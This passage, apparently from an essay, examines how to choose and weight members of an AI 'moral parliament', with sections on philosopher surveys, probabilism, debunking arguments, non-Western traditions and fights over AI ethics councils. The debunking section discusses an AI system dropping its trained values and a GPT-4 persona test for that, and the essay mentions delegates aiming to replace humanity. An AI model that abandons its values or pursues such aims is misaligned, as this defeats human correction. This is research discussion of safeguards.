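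A survey of experts can readily supply numbers. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take an online survey in October and November 2020, and 1,785 (23%) completed it. They invited regular members of philosophy departments in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Ireland, but elsewhere only philosophers who had published in English. About 56% of the respondents worked in the United States, and 80% in those six countries.

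One question asked respondents to choose among deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics, with no option from a non-Western tradition. They could accept a theory or merely lean towards it, and the published totals combine the two. They could also judge each theory separately, write in an alternative or skip the question. Of the 1,741 who answered, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology and 31% consequentialism. These figures add up to 100% only by coincidence, because some people are counted under two or three theories and others under none.

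PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, on the project's website, also gives the share of respondents who chose only one theory: 25% for virtue ethics, 21% for consequentialism and 20% for deontology. About 16% accepted more than one theory and 18% gave some other answer. Some in this last group wrote in pluralism, and others wrote in particularism, the view that moral judgement does not depend on general principles.

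A designer could turn these answers into 100 seats in several ways:

| Whose answers count | Virtue ethics | Deontology | Consequentialism | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who chose one theory | 38 | 30 | 32 | 0 |
| One vote for every theory a person accepted | 37 | 32 | 31 | 0 |
| Everyone, with separate seats for those who chose several theories or none | 25 | 20 | 21 | 34 |

The first two parliaments look almost the same, but deontology is the smallest party in one and consequentialism in the other. This could change the winner under ranked-choice voting, which first eliminates the option with the fewest votes. The second method also gives a philosopher who accepts all three theories three times as much influence as one who accepts a single theory.

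In the first two parliaments, any two of the three schools can outvote the other. In the third parliament, even the largest two have only 46 seats together, so the 34 others hold the balance of power, and it is unclear how their delegates should vote. A philosopher who accepts both deontology and virtue ethics might think that each is right about different questions, or that they are one theory. An agnostic may have no position for a delegate to argue.

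Delegates for the three schools could misrepresent the respondents too. In the footbridge case, 382 philosophers would push the man, but 532 accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Even if all 45 people who skipped the footbridge question were consequentialists, at least 19% of the consequentialists didn't choose to push. A persona told to argue for consequentialism might support pushing without reservation, and so be stricter than many of the people whose answers gave it a seat.

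### Are philosophers experts on what is right?

Bourget and Chalmers offer their survey as a record for historians and as evidence for claims about what philosophers believe. They don't claim that its results are a guide to the truth because, they write, it is "not clear" whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth.

The case for trusting philosophers is that they know the arguments. Most people have never heard of contractarianism and would struggle to say how likely it is to be true. A philosopher can explain what the theory implies, give the standard objections to it, and notice when someone's opinions contradict one another. This knowledge would help anyone drawing up a list of frameworks decide, for example, whether two entries are really the same or whether a Kantian persona is faithful to Kant.

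Someone can know a theory thoroughly without knowing whether it is true. Doctors who misread a scan may discover the mistake when the surgeon operates and learn from it, but moral philosophers never get a comparable check on their judgements. Training doesn't seem to remove ordinary biases either. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), found that the order of a set of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' judgements about as much as other people's.

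Specialists' views on eating meat are hard to interpret for another reason. Studying the arguments may make people more likely to oppose eating meat, or people who already worry about animals may be more likely to become ethicists. Bourget and Chalmers cite an earlier study in which 60% of ethicists and 45% of other philosophers rated eating meat negatively. In their own survey the gap was smaller, with 49% of specialists in normative ethics favouring vegetarianism or veganism, against 45% of all respondents.

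This kind of selection can produce an apparent expert consensus even if nobody has learned anything. Suppose 20% of philosophy students believe a theory, and they are twice as likely as the others to become professional philosophers. The theory will then have the support of

$$\frac{2 \times 0.2}{2 \times 0.2 + 0.8} = 33\%$$

of the profession, without a single person changing their mind. Few philosophers seem to change their minds later. Among those who took both this survey and its predecessor in 2009, most shifts in support for a position were under two percentage points, although virtue ethics gained about four and consequentialism lost about four.

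Religion may influence who becomes a philosopher. Only 19% of the respondents accepted or leaned towards theism, and belief in God was one of the two best single predictors of a philosopher's other answers, though a weak one. A profession that attracted more religious people might therefore have favoured different frameworks for seats. Bourget and Chalmers found that most results changed little when they adjusted for respondents' gender and specialism. But this adjustment corrects only for philosophers who didn't reply, so it can't show how the results would change if different people had entered the profession.

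Suppose that philosophers do have some moral expertise. The seats still shouldn't simply match their numbers. Imagine that one of the three theories is true, and that each philosopher who chose a single theory had a 36% chance of choosing the true one and a 32% chance of choosing each of the others. That is barely better than guessing. Virtue ethics had 436 such supporters and consequentialism 373. If all of them judged independently, and the theories started out equally likely, the odds in favour of virtue ethics over consequentialism would be

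$$\left(\frac{0.36}{0.32}\right)^{436-373} \approx 1{,}670 \text{ to } 1$$

and virtue ethics would deserve practically every seat. But philosophers share teachers, reading lists and intuitions. If the correlation between any two philosophers' judgements is $\rho = 0.1$, the $n = 1{,}152$ who chose one theory provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} \approx 10$$

independent judges. The seats would then be roughly 35 for virtue ethics, 33 for consequentialism and 32 for deontology. The same survey can thus support a near-monopoly or near-equality, depending on how independent its respondents are, and nobody has measured that. Seats in proportion to headcount represent the profession, which is a reasonable aim only if there is some reason to want the profession represented.

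### What counted as an authority for Catholic theologians

Catholic theologians argued for centuries about how far expert opinion can justify an action. Newberry and Ord point to them as an exception to the general neglect of moral uncertainty before the late twentieth century. In 1577, the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed what became known as probabilism: a person may follow a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. An opinion was probable if it had good enough arguments or authorities behind it to persuade many prudent people, and it did not have to be more likely than not. On the prevailing account, it was enough for five or six learned theologians to reach the opinion independently, and a single theologian of very high standing could be enough.

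Probabilism has a rule for admitting opinions but none for weighting them. Once an opinion has enough support, a person may act on it, even if the alternatives have more. If each of Kira's four views had a respected theologian's support, she could eat any of the three meals, because each is permissible on at least one view.

Blaise Pascal made this objection in his *Provincial Letters* of 1656 and 1657, in which a Jesuit explains the doctrine to a visitor. Theologians disagreed about so much that anyone who searched long enough could find an authority to permit almost anything. The doctrine therefore gave people who wanted to do wrong a reason to look for an expert who would approve.

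Probabilists did limit their doctrine. They didn't count theologians who merely repeated others towards the five or six, a sensible rule that a survey of philosophers lacks. A priest who was unsure whether midnight had passed could not treat it as Saturday to eat meat and also as Friday to put off his prayers. The doctrine also didn't apply where another person's established rights were at stake. That last limit would exclude many of the decisions people want an AI parliament to make, such as how a hospital should allocate ventilators, where patients' rights are at stake.

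Other theologians proposed stricter rules. Probabiliorists allowed people to follow the more permissive opinion only if it was the more probable one, which resembles My Favourite Option. Rigorists told people in doubt to take the morally safer course. In 1656, the governing assembly of the Dominicans, Medina's order, urged all Dominicans to adopt probabiliorism, and most later did. A count of Dominican experts would have shown a large change of opinion, but some of that change came from loyalty to the order rather than better arguments.

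A moral parliament with a weighting rule partly answers Pascal's objection. A convenient opinion may get seats, but its delegates can't decide the outcome unless they have enough seats or make a deal with other delegates. The objection still applies to the choice of members. If a framework needs only a handful of respected supporters to be admitted, a company that wants a permissive AI system can find several permissive frameworks that qualify. If every framework then gets the same number of seats, the company has in effect chosen the majority.

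### Does evolution undermine the seats?

Experts and ordinary people might also share the same errors, which no survey would reveal. Dale and Saad consider this possibility through evolutionary debunking arguments. They compare moral beliefs to a belief acquired by taking a pill. Suppose you think baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you think so. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Debunking arguments claim that natural selection shaped our values in the same way, favouring those that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true.

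Philosophers have used some of these arguments against particular values, such as egoism, the duties and prohibitions of deontology, and the belief that humans matter more than other animals. An argument of this kind could change the seats even if Kira were only partly convinced. Suppose one leads her to lower her credence in Human Welfare from 40% to 20%. Once her credences are rescaled to add up to 100%, Human Welfare has 25%, Vertebrate Welfare 37.5%, No Pork 25% and Animal Welfare 12.5%. Vertebrate Welfare, which forbids the pie, is now the largest party. Dale and Saad note that debunking can also add members, because people who lose confidence in their favourite views may have to take seriously some views they used to dismiss.

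A broader argument applies to all moral beliefs at once. If it reduces Kira's credence in every view by the same proportion, the seats stay the same, because they depend only on the relative sizes of her credences. She could come to think that all four views were probably false and still have the same parliament, though she would have much less reason to trust its decisions.

Dale and Saad argue that anti-realism doesn't remove the worry that evolution has distorted our moral beliefs. If no moral facts exist independently of us, natural selection can't have led us away from them. But the claim that morality depends on our attitudes is itself a claim about how things are, and evolution may have misled us about that too. A constructivist's moral beliefs are also open to doubt, because on the constructivist's view a moral belief is false if careful reflection would lead people to give it up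 once they understood its origins.

Dale and Saad are more interested in what happens when an AI system encounters debunking arguments. An advanced system that evaluates them badly might abandon values that people had trained it to hold. Hiding the arguments probably wouldn't work, because a capable system could find or reconstruct them. Training it to accept all of them would be dangerous, and training it to accept only the good ones would require examples that experts agree on, which don't exist. Dale and Saad conclude that a system should err on the side of changing its values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response won't make a dangerous system safe.

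This leads them to propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when a large share of its members agree. They hope that an argument that misleads one member will fail to persuade others, so that the parliament does nothing and people have time to correct it. In a test they suggest, three copies of GPT-4 act as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers give them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has a purely evolutionary origin. The members then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is imaginary. The parliament passes the test if at least one member votes no.

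Unlike the seats in Kira's parliament, the seats in this one are meant to keep the members from all making the same mistake, so a theory may deserve one even if it is probably false. If the parliament requires unanimity, giving a likely theory extra seats adds nothing, because a single delegate can already block any action. Debunking therefore does less damage to this design than to one that assigns seats by credence. It could still affect the rules, since, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, beliefs about which procedures are fair may themselves have evolved because they helped people cooperate.

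The protection depends on how independent the members are. If each of three members has a 10% chance of accepting a bad argument, and their errors are independent, all three will accept it only 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the figure is 10%, and the two extra members add no protection. Three copies of one model with different instructions may be closer to always making the same errors, particularly if personas drift towards the model's default. Dale and Saad suggest varying the members' architecture and training data as well as their instructions, and perhaps preventing them from debating, since debate could spread a bad argument from one member to the rest. But preventing debate would also prevent the bargaining that Bostrom's parliament was designed to encourage.

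The design also assumes that doing nothing for a while is safer than acting wrongly. Dale and Saad accept that this assumption fails in combat and on a motorway. It would also fail in Zohny's hospital case, where a panel that can't agree leaves every patient waiting for a ventilator. The designers would need a default policy for such deadlocks, and choosing one would mean deciding the moral question before the parliament met.

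## Which moral traditions are usually left out, and may any view be refused?

The survey whose results could be used to fill a parliament with virtue ethicists, deontologists and consequentialists included no option from outside the West. AI researchers mostly start from the same three theories. A designer who wants a wider list has to decide which traditions to add and what they would gain from a seat. The designer must also decide whether to refuse views that most people would not want in the parliament.

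### The usual three theories

The 172 alignment papers covered by *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* drew their ethics mainly from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, which *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) calls "the three major traditions in normative ethics". The reviewers found that researchers neglected non-Western ethical systems, and they cite an earlier survey of artificial moral agents that reached a similar conclusion.

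The review's method probably exaggerates the gap. The reviewers searched one database for English-language computer science papers published up to November 2023, and dropped 13 papers that had no English version. When early results included virtue ethics and the social contract, they ran an extra search for those topics, which favoured ideas the field was already discussing. They also acknowledge that a Western team interpreted the results. So the review is good evidence of what computer scientists publish in English, but weaker evidence of what has been written elsewhere or since.

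The models that might play the delegates lean the same way. Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, gave five OpenAI models moral dilemmas along with instructions about which values to put first. GPT-4 followed the instructions almost perfectly, but most of the models, including GPT-4, still favoured the democratic and self-expression values typical of Western and English-speaking societies over traditional ones. Those models are now old, but *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) still lists training on mostly English text as a source of Western bias, which may persist in multilingual settings. A designer who asks a model to suggest the important frameworks may therefore get the usual three.

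### One ventilator and three more traditions

Suppose an AI system advises an intensive care unit. A woman of 70 is on the last ventilator and slowly improving when a man of 40 arrives with a better chance of survival. The system must recommend whether to give him her ventilator. A consequentialist compares the expected benefits, a deontologist asks whether taking it away would breach a duty to the woman, and a virtue ethicist asks what a just and compassionate doctor would do.

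Islamic jurists reason from scripture and precedent, with the help of legal maxims. Under one maxim, people may not remove a harm by causing an equal or greater one. The standard example is a starving person, who may not take food from someone else who is starving. Some scholars conclude that doctors may not take a ventilator from a patient whose life they could equally save. *Islamic ethical perspectives on the allocation of limited critical care resources* (Saleh and Ghaly, 2020) proposes a clinical algorithm.

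A Kantian might also leave the woman on her ventilator, as Zohny's Kantian persona would have done, so the verdict may not be new. But under the maxim the prohibition depends on a medical finding, so it could be lifted if the woman's prognosis changed. Another principle, that intentions matter in judging an act, allows a patient to give up scarce treatment for someone else's sake. A delegate could therefore propose asking patients on admission whether they would do so, which none of Zohny's four policies included. By contrast, a South African proposal, *Prioritising 'already-scarce' intensive care unit resources in the midst of COVID-19*, would let a triage team move a ventilator to a patient with a better prognosis because that does more for the population's health, so the woman could lose hers while she was still improving. It would also have staff describe ventilation to families from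 the start as a time-limited trial.

Confucian role ethicists start from a person's relationships, chiefly five: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, friend and friend, and ruler and subject. On this view, the woman's son owes her things he does not owe the man. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, a study of palliative care in mainland China, describes caring for ageing parents as a duty a child cannot decline. It argues that the standard Western principles of medical ethics, such as respect for the individual patient's autonomy, do not recognise such duties enough.

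A Confucian delegate would therefore ask who should receive the system's recommendation and who may answer it. *Improving Chinese patients' autonomy in medical decision-making through policy frameworks* explains that Article 1219 of China's Civil Code already requires doctors to inform close relatives and obtain their authorisation when it would be inappropriate to inform the patient. The delegate might also object if a chatbot broke the news. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) suggests that Confucians would be cautious about relationships with AI systems, which lack the felt emotion and human connection that the tradition considers essential. Role ethics gives less guidance on which patient should have the ventilator, because the man has a family too.

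Ubuntu is a family of African moral ideas often expressed as "a person is a person through other persons". In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Mussie (2026) uses it to examine AI systems that support clinical decisions in Africa. He argues that such a system can leave doctors formally in charge while moving authority and responsibility away from the people who know the patient. He proposes a relational impact assessment of how a system affects trust, family and community involvement, responsibility, and the authority of local knowledge. Older patients and health workers interviewed by Mussie and colleagues in Ethiopia said that a family's wishes could outweigh both the patient's preferences and the practitioner's advice.

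The system might therefore recommend the right patient and still fail this assessment, for example because nurses no longer felt able to question it. *A Relational Approach to Rationing in a Time of Pandemic* (Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Ewuoso, 2021) applies similar ideas to rationing, offering a relational alternative to rules that count only lives saved. *Realizing Ubuntu in Global Health* uses Ubuntu accounts of solidarity, relational justice and sufficiency to criticise COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid vaccines. A delegate who took solidarity seriously might refuse to choose between the two patients until someone had asked whether a nearby hospital had a spare ventilator.

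Mussie warns against a simple contrast between an African emphasis on relationships and Western individualism, because care ethicists and feminist philosophers also see people as shaped by their relationships. A parliament with a care ethicist, like Zohny's first panel, would include some of what Ubuntu adds, but care ethics isn't one of the usual three theories either.

### Who speaks for a tradition?

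There is no single "Islamic view" for a delegate to represent. In FIMA's *IMJ Guidelines during COVID 19 pandemic* (2020), published by a federation of Islamic medical associations, one contributor argued from a maxim against causing harm that doctors could decide not to resuscitate any patient with Covid, because the lives of the health workers treating them should come first. Other scholars have set out when doctors may withdraw a ventilator, and have accepted several ways of allocating ventilators. Two Islamic delegates could therefore vote on opposite sides, each citing respectable authorities.

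Islam at least has recognised interpreters. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a body of jurists, addressed the pandemic in its *2020 Second Medical Fiqh Symposium* (2020). Padela, Ali and Yusuf (2021), in *Aligning Medical and Muslim Morality*, report that religious scholars sometimes issued pandemic rulings alone, but more often worked with Muslim clinicians. Padela and colleagues also distinguish arguments rooted in Sunni legal theory from the religious experience of ordinary Muslims. A designer could base Islam's delegate on either, and Shia jurists would want a different one again.

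Ubuntu has no comparable council. Mussie reports that critics say some versions romanticise community, hide conflicts and inequalities of power, or leave too little room for individual rights and dissent. Others doubt that Ubuntu represents a single African worldview. Confucian authority is also contested, and *Who defines good and bad?*, a study based on Eastern culture, examines where a family's power over end-of-life care should stop. A designer who writes one short persona for any of these traditions takes a side in a dispute they may not know about.

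Giving every tradition a seat can also mean assuming that each one ranks the options. *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare* describes Ubuntu as a way of life that doesn't fit the conventional Western idea of a philosophical theory. *Combating the Coronavirus Pandemic* appeals to a Confucian ethics of virtue, family and harmony. In this kind of Confucianism, rules are implicit in rituals and social practices, and no list of them is complete.

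Islamic jurists traditionally sort acts into five classes, from obligatory to forbidden. A jurist might find two ventilator policies permissible and two forbidden. Under the Borda rule, with half a point for each tie, each permissible policy gets 2.5 points and each forbidden one gets 0.5. The jurist can put only two points between a policy he accepts and one he considers a grave sin. A utilitarian who ranks all four can put three points between her first and last choices, even if she thinks they differ only slightly. Approval voting avoids this by letting the jurist approve both permissible policies.

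Rao and colleagues allow for incomplete answers differently. Their instructions to a model can leave some principles unranked, and if those principles conflict, the model should say it can't resolve the dilemma. A parliament could let its delegates abstain in such cases, but each abstention would leave the decision to the traditions that always have an answer.

### The token seat

A tradition can have a seat in the parliament and still have no effect on its decisions. Suppose a parliament of seven has two delegates each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and one for Ubuntu, and each Western pair always votes together. On any yes-or-no question, at least two of the three pairs must agree, and their four votes are a majority. The Ubuntu delegate therefore never changes the result, though the company could still describe the parliament as representing African ethics.

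A real lottery would give the Ubuntu delegate a one in seven chance of prevailing even when outvoted. A guaranteed right to put an option on the ballot might help the delegate more, because others could support a search for a spare ventilator without accepting Ubuntu. A designer can test for tokenism by removing the seat and checking whether any decision or proposal changes. The debates would need to be repeated, because the results could also differ by chance.

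The alignment review relays a related warning that engineers building hybrid systems may pick convenient features out of an ethical theory and ignore how they fit together. A designer might take "harmony" from Confucianism because it makes for a polite chatbot, but leave out the duties between parents and children that give the word much of its meaning.

Rao and colleagues would avoid a single worldwide list. They argue that language models should reason soundly from whatever values they receive, and that each application's developers and users should supply those values. A hospital in Cairo could then seat several schools of Islamic law, and one in Accra several versions of Ubuntu, so neither tradition would depend on a single token delegate. But a Coptic Christian patient in Cairo would have the same objection to the hospital's list as a Muslim might have to a Californian company's. A truly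 neutral model would also apply a policy that ranked people by birth as readily as any other.

### Should religions get seats by number of believers?

Roughly three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, but theists were a minority in Bourget and Chalmers's survey of philosophers. If the parliament is meant to represent the people it affects, seating religions in proportion to their followers would correct that mismatch. Believers would not have to translate their convictions into secular terms to have them counted. The company building the AI would also find it harder to tilt the result, because follower counts come from censuses and surveys it doesn't control.

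Belonging to a religion is poor evidence of a person's moral views. The Catholic Church teaches that contraception is wrong, but most American Catholics disagree. Allocating seats by number of believers therefore leaves open whether believers or their religious authorities should control the votes. Suppose Muslims get 25 of 100 seats, about their share of the world's population, and are divided 60 to 40 against moving a ventilator. If one council of jurists controls the seats and opposes the move, it casts all 25 votes against. If the seats follow believers' opinions, 15 votes are against and 10 are in favour, which reduces the margin from 25 to five.

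It also leaves out small religions and most secular theories. Jews are about 0.2% of the world's population, too few for a seat in a parliament of 100, although Jewish medical ethics is an old and detailed tradition. Nobody counts how many people are Kantians. In countries that punish people for leaving a religion, the official number of believers includes some who have stopped believing.

If seats should reflect how likely a view is to be true, headcounts are an even weaker guide. Most believers learned their religion from their parents, so their judgements are no more independent than those of philosophers who share teachers. A religious view might still deserve seats, but only on the strength of its arguments. Headcounts make most sense when seats represent people, and in that case it would be simpler to ask believers what they think about ventilators.

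### Reasonable disagreement as an admission rule

Unlike the traditions discussed so far, some views have no sympathetic defenders. John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) is the most influential account of which views a liberal society must take seriously.

Rawls argued that people who live under free institutions will always disagree about religion and morality, even if nobody is stupid or selfish. Evidence is complicated, people weigh it differently, moral concepts have unclear boundaries, and people's different experiences shape their judgements. He called these the burdens of judgement. In his account, reasonable people offer fair terms of cooperation to others as free and equal citizens, and keep to those terms if others do. They also accept that the burdens of judgement apply to themselves, so they don't use state power to suppress other reasonable views. Rawls held that a basic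 law is legitimate if reasonable citizens could accept the grounds for it, and that it doesn't have to satisfy people who reject fair cooperation altogether.

Rawls was writing about constitutions, but a designer could turn his idea into an admission rule that gives a framework a seat if someone could hold it and still offer fair terms to people who don't. The rule doesn't depend on whether a framework is true, so a Catholic and a utilitarian can both pass, even if each thinks the other badly mistaken. The utilitarian delegates in Hendrycks's story, who want to replace humanity with digital beings, would presumably fail, although ordinary utilitarians would not.

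Rawls tests a liberal order by asking whether reasonable people could accept it, but his definition of "reasonable" already includes a commitment to treating everyone as free and equal. In *John Rawls and the Political Coercion of Unreasonable People* (2000), Marilyn Friedman objected that this makes agreement too easy, because his definition excludes people who reject liberal values as unreasonable. Some of Rawls's followers accept this exclusion. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong argues that political liberals should work out what people who already believe in freedom and equality can justify to one another, and that they don't have to persuade anyone else.

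That reply may be good enough for a democracy whose citizens mostly share those beliefs, but we can't assume that the users of an AI system in a hundred countries share them. Rawls relaxed the test when he turned to international relations. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he imagined a Muslim country, Kazanistan, that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but tolerates other religions and consults its minorities. He thought liberal societies should accept it as a member in good standing. A delegate for Kazanistan's public philosophy would probably fail Rawls's original test but pass the relaxed one.

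A strict test for admitting frameworks could exclude the traditions a designer might have just added, leaving only the three theories the parliament started with. If a framework has to treat people as equals in every relationship, versions of Confucianism that subordinate wives to husbands would fail, along with many traditional religions. Most of these traditions would pass if a framework only had to respect some basic rights.

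### The Old Families

The objection to Rawls's test is weaker when the test is applied to a doctrine that denies some people equal worth. In a hypothetical new poll of the region with the fish farms, 7% of the public support a fourth view, that of the Old Families. They hold that descendants of the first settlers matter more than everyone else, and they want the farms to discharge their waste near the newcomers' villages. People First now has 48%, River Care 43% and Fish Welfare still 2%.

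Rawls's test excludes the Old Families because they don't offer the newcomers fair terms. Even a critic who thinks the test is circular might welcome this result. But the test is harder to apply when a doctrine's inequality is less obvious. Disability-rights advocates argue that ranking treatments by quality-adjusted life years values disabled people's lives less, though many utilitarians who use the measure would deny it. Fish Welfare delegates might say that People First denies trout equal worth. Whoever applies the test has to decide which of these complaints count.

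The admission rule also changes the vote on farming methods, about which the Old Families have no settled opinion.

| Admission rule | People First | River Care | Old Families | Fish Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit every view | 48 | 43 | 7 | 2 |
| Refuse views that deny equal worth | 52 | 46 | 0 | 2 |
| Require 5% support | 49 | 44 | 7 | 0 |
| Require 10% support | 53 | 47 | 0 | 0 |

Refusing the Old Families gives People First a majority, so it can keep the current farming methods without bargaining. The refusal removes the Old Families' votes on fish as well as on newcomers. In a parliament that represents people, the designers could reduce this side effect by letting supporters of a refused view name a second choice, as ranked-choice voting does.

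**Admitting every view** spares the designers from judging any of them. This is an advantage because past majorities have been wrong about which views were dangerous. A slaveholding society that refused seats to views it thought dangerous might well have started with abolitionism. But the approach assumes that a small delegation has little influence, and the Old Families have a lot. Their seven votes decide between the current methods, which have 48 votes, and the joint rule on pens and stunning, which has 45 from River Care and Fish Welfare. The same bargaining that protects Kira's minorities gives each side a reason to offer the Old Families the waste site in return for their votes. In a real lottery like Hendrycks's, they wouldn't even need a deal, because their plan would win about 70 times in a thousand votes.

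Giving an objectionable view a low weight is a safer way to contain it when one person's credences determine the seats. If Kira gives a racist doctrine a credence of one in a million, it gets no delegate in a parliament of 100. But that depends on her credences being good, and a poll can give the doctrine a much larger share.

**A minimum level of support** keeps small parties out of many legislatures. Germany generally requires 5% of the national vote but exempts parties that represent recognised national minorities. The assumption behind a threshold is that leaving out views with little support does little harm. This is unrelated to whether a view is hateful. In the region, a 5% threshold excludes the people worried about fish and keeps the people who despise their neighbours. A 10% threshold excludes both groups and again gives People First a majority.

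High thresholds can distort a parliament badly. In Turkey's 2002 election, which had a 10% threshold, one party won about two thirds of the seats with 34% of the vote, because nearly half of voters had chosen parties or independents who won no seats. A threshold also reverses the advantage of splitting, because a theory that divides into versions may lose all its seats. Sunni and Shia jurists, or several African traditions, would have to share a delegate to get in, which again raises the question of who speaks for whom. A parliament with only 100 seats has a threshold even if it doesn't set one, because a view with a 0.1% share is too small to get a whole delegate.

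**Placing rights beyond the vote** admits every view but limits what the members can decide. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would remove its guarantee of human dignity. In the region, the designers could rule that no policy may impose pollution on people because of their ancestry. The Old Families would keep their seats and could vote on whether to stun trout, but neither of the larger parties could win their votes by agreeing to pollute the newcomers' villages. This rules out the deal that makes the Old Families dangerous, and nobody has to decide whether their supporters are reasonable people.

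The approach assumes that the designers can agree on the rights before the parliament meets. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), Jeremy Waldron argued that citizens disagree about rights as sincerely as about anything else, so taking decisions about rights away from elected legislatures disrespects the people who lose the argument. Agreement on a short list of rights may still be easier to reach than agreement on a theory. In 1948, the United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The abstaining states included South Africa, which was then building apartheid, so even this list lacked the agreement of those it would have restrained most.

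Someone also has to interpret the list. The Old Families could propose the same waste site and call it the cheapest. A rule against mentioning ancestry would not block this, so the designers might also forbid policies that treat people differently according to where they live. In Zohny's hospital, that second rule could have blocked the lottery that won both debates, because the lottery slightly favoured people from deprived areas. The wording of a right can therefore remove a choice that the delegates thought was theirs to make.

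The safest list is probably a short one that rules out treating anyone as worth less because of birth and leaves disputes between decent frameworks to the vote. A longer list could settle the case of the last ventilator in advance. If the designers gave every patient a right to keep a ventilator already in use, the woman of 70 would keep hers, and the consequentialist delegates would have no say in the case. Giving every patient a right to the treatment most likely to save lives overall would instead leave the Kantian and many of the Islamic jurists without a say.

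## How has the choice of members become a political dispute?

No AI system in public use appears to run on a moral parliament, so nobody has yet fought over the seats in one. But people have fought over seats on ethics councils and over the values that companies train into their models. A seat is worth fighting over because it affects many decisions. If a parliament makes a million decisions a year and one delegate changes one in every thousand, that delegate changes a thousand decisions a year. A group that cares about those decisions can contest the seat once instead of contesting each decision.

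### Google's eight advisers

In March 2019, Google appointed eight outsiders to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. They included economists, philosophers, policymakers and technologists, and were to meet four times a year and write reports on the company's AI projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Google had adopted ethical principles for AI the year before, after an employee revolt over a military contract. *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (Bergen, 2019) explained that the council was meant to help the company apply those principles.

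Two of the appointments were controversial. Dyan Gibbens ran a company that developed autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI for drone images. Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, drew much more anger. A group of employees published an open letter on 1 April that called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and demanded her removal (quoted in Fortune, 2019). Nearly 2,500 employees and more than 300 outside experts and advocates signed it, according to Common Dreams' *Worker Power Wins* (2019).

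Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. James wrote in the *Washington Post* that month that she had wanted to help make AI more responsible and had faced hostility.

The employees objected to what James's appointment implied about which views Google considered respectable. They can hardly have feared that she would outvote the others, since the council could only advise and she would have been one of eight members. A seat gives a view some power, but it also marks the view as one that decent people may hold, and giving the view fewer seats doesn't change that. In the region with the fish farms, the newcomers might object to a single seat for the Old Families even if it could never affect a vote. Conservatives could likewise take offence at James's removal, because it suggested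 that their views had no place in a discussion of ethics.

Roughly 2.5% of the about 100,000 people then employed by Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed. The signers had influence because Google depended on its staff and the dispute was embarrassing. Google's users, who were far more numerous, had no comparable way to object.

Employees could object to a persona that argued for James's views as strongly as they objected to James, so that complaint would also apply to a moral parliament. The complaint about Gibbens would mostly not apply, because it concerned her business and a persona doesn't have one. But critics might direct that complaint at the company that writes the persona, since it does have a business.

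### Half the seats for industry

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed a much larger group of experts in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. One of the group's 52 members was Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. In his slides *AI at the service of society* (2019), he counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society, and complained that only four were philosophers.

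Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, included trade associations in their count of industry members and reached a total of 26, exactly half the group. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, told them that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times. One member worked for SAP, another led the trade association Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman sat on SAP's supervisory board. A moral theory can gain extra representation in a similar way by splitting into several versions.

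Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, government scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger says that industry members then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed. The guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, did not use "red lines" or "non-negotiable", and referred instead to tensions between principles that people should weigh and document.

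Metzinger called the result ["a compromise of which I am not proud"](#), though he also thought it the best document of its kind in the world. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the organisation's head and a member of the group, welcomed the guidelines as the work of a "very diverse" group. Both descriptions of the membership can be accurate, because people from many backgrounds can share a financial interest in weak rules.

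The account of how the red lines disappeared comes mainly from members who wanted to keep them, and Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on it to Klöver and Fanta. The number of industry members also doesn't explain every deletion. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become conscious. It shrank to a footnote after two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw. So more seats for philosophers might not have saved Metzinger's text.

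The decision rule also mattered. Under majority voting, 26 of 52 members can block any proposal but can't pass one alone. The timetable in Metzinger's slides shows that the group was aiming for consensus, which lets far fewer members block a proposal. Such a rule is a safeguard in Dale and Saad's parliament of AI systems, but in Brussels deadlock led to a weaker document. Whether a veto makes a parliament safer depends on whether its members are voting to permit an action or to forbid one.

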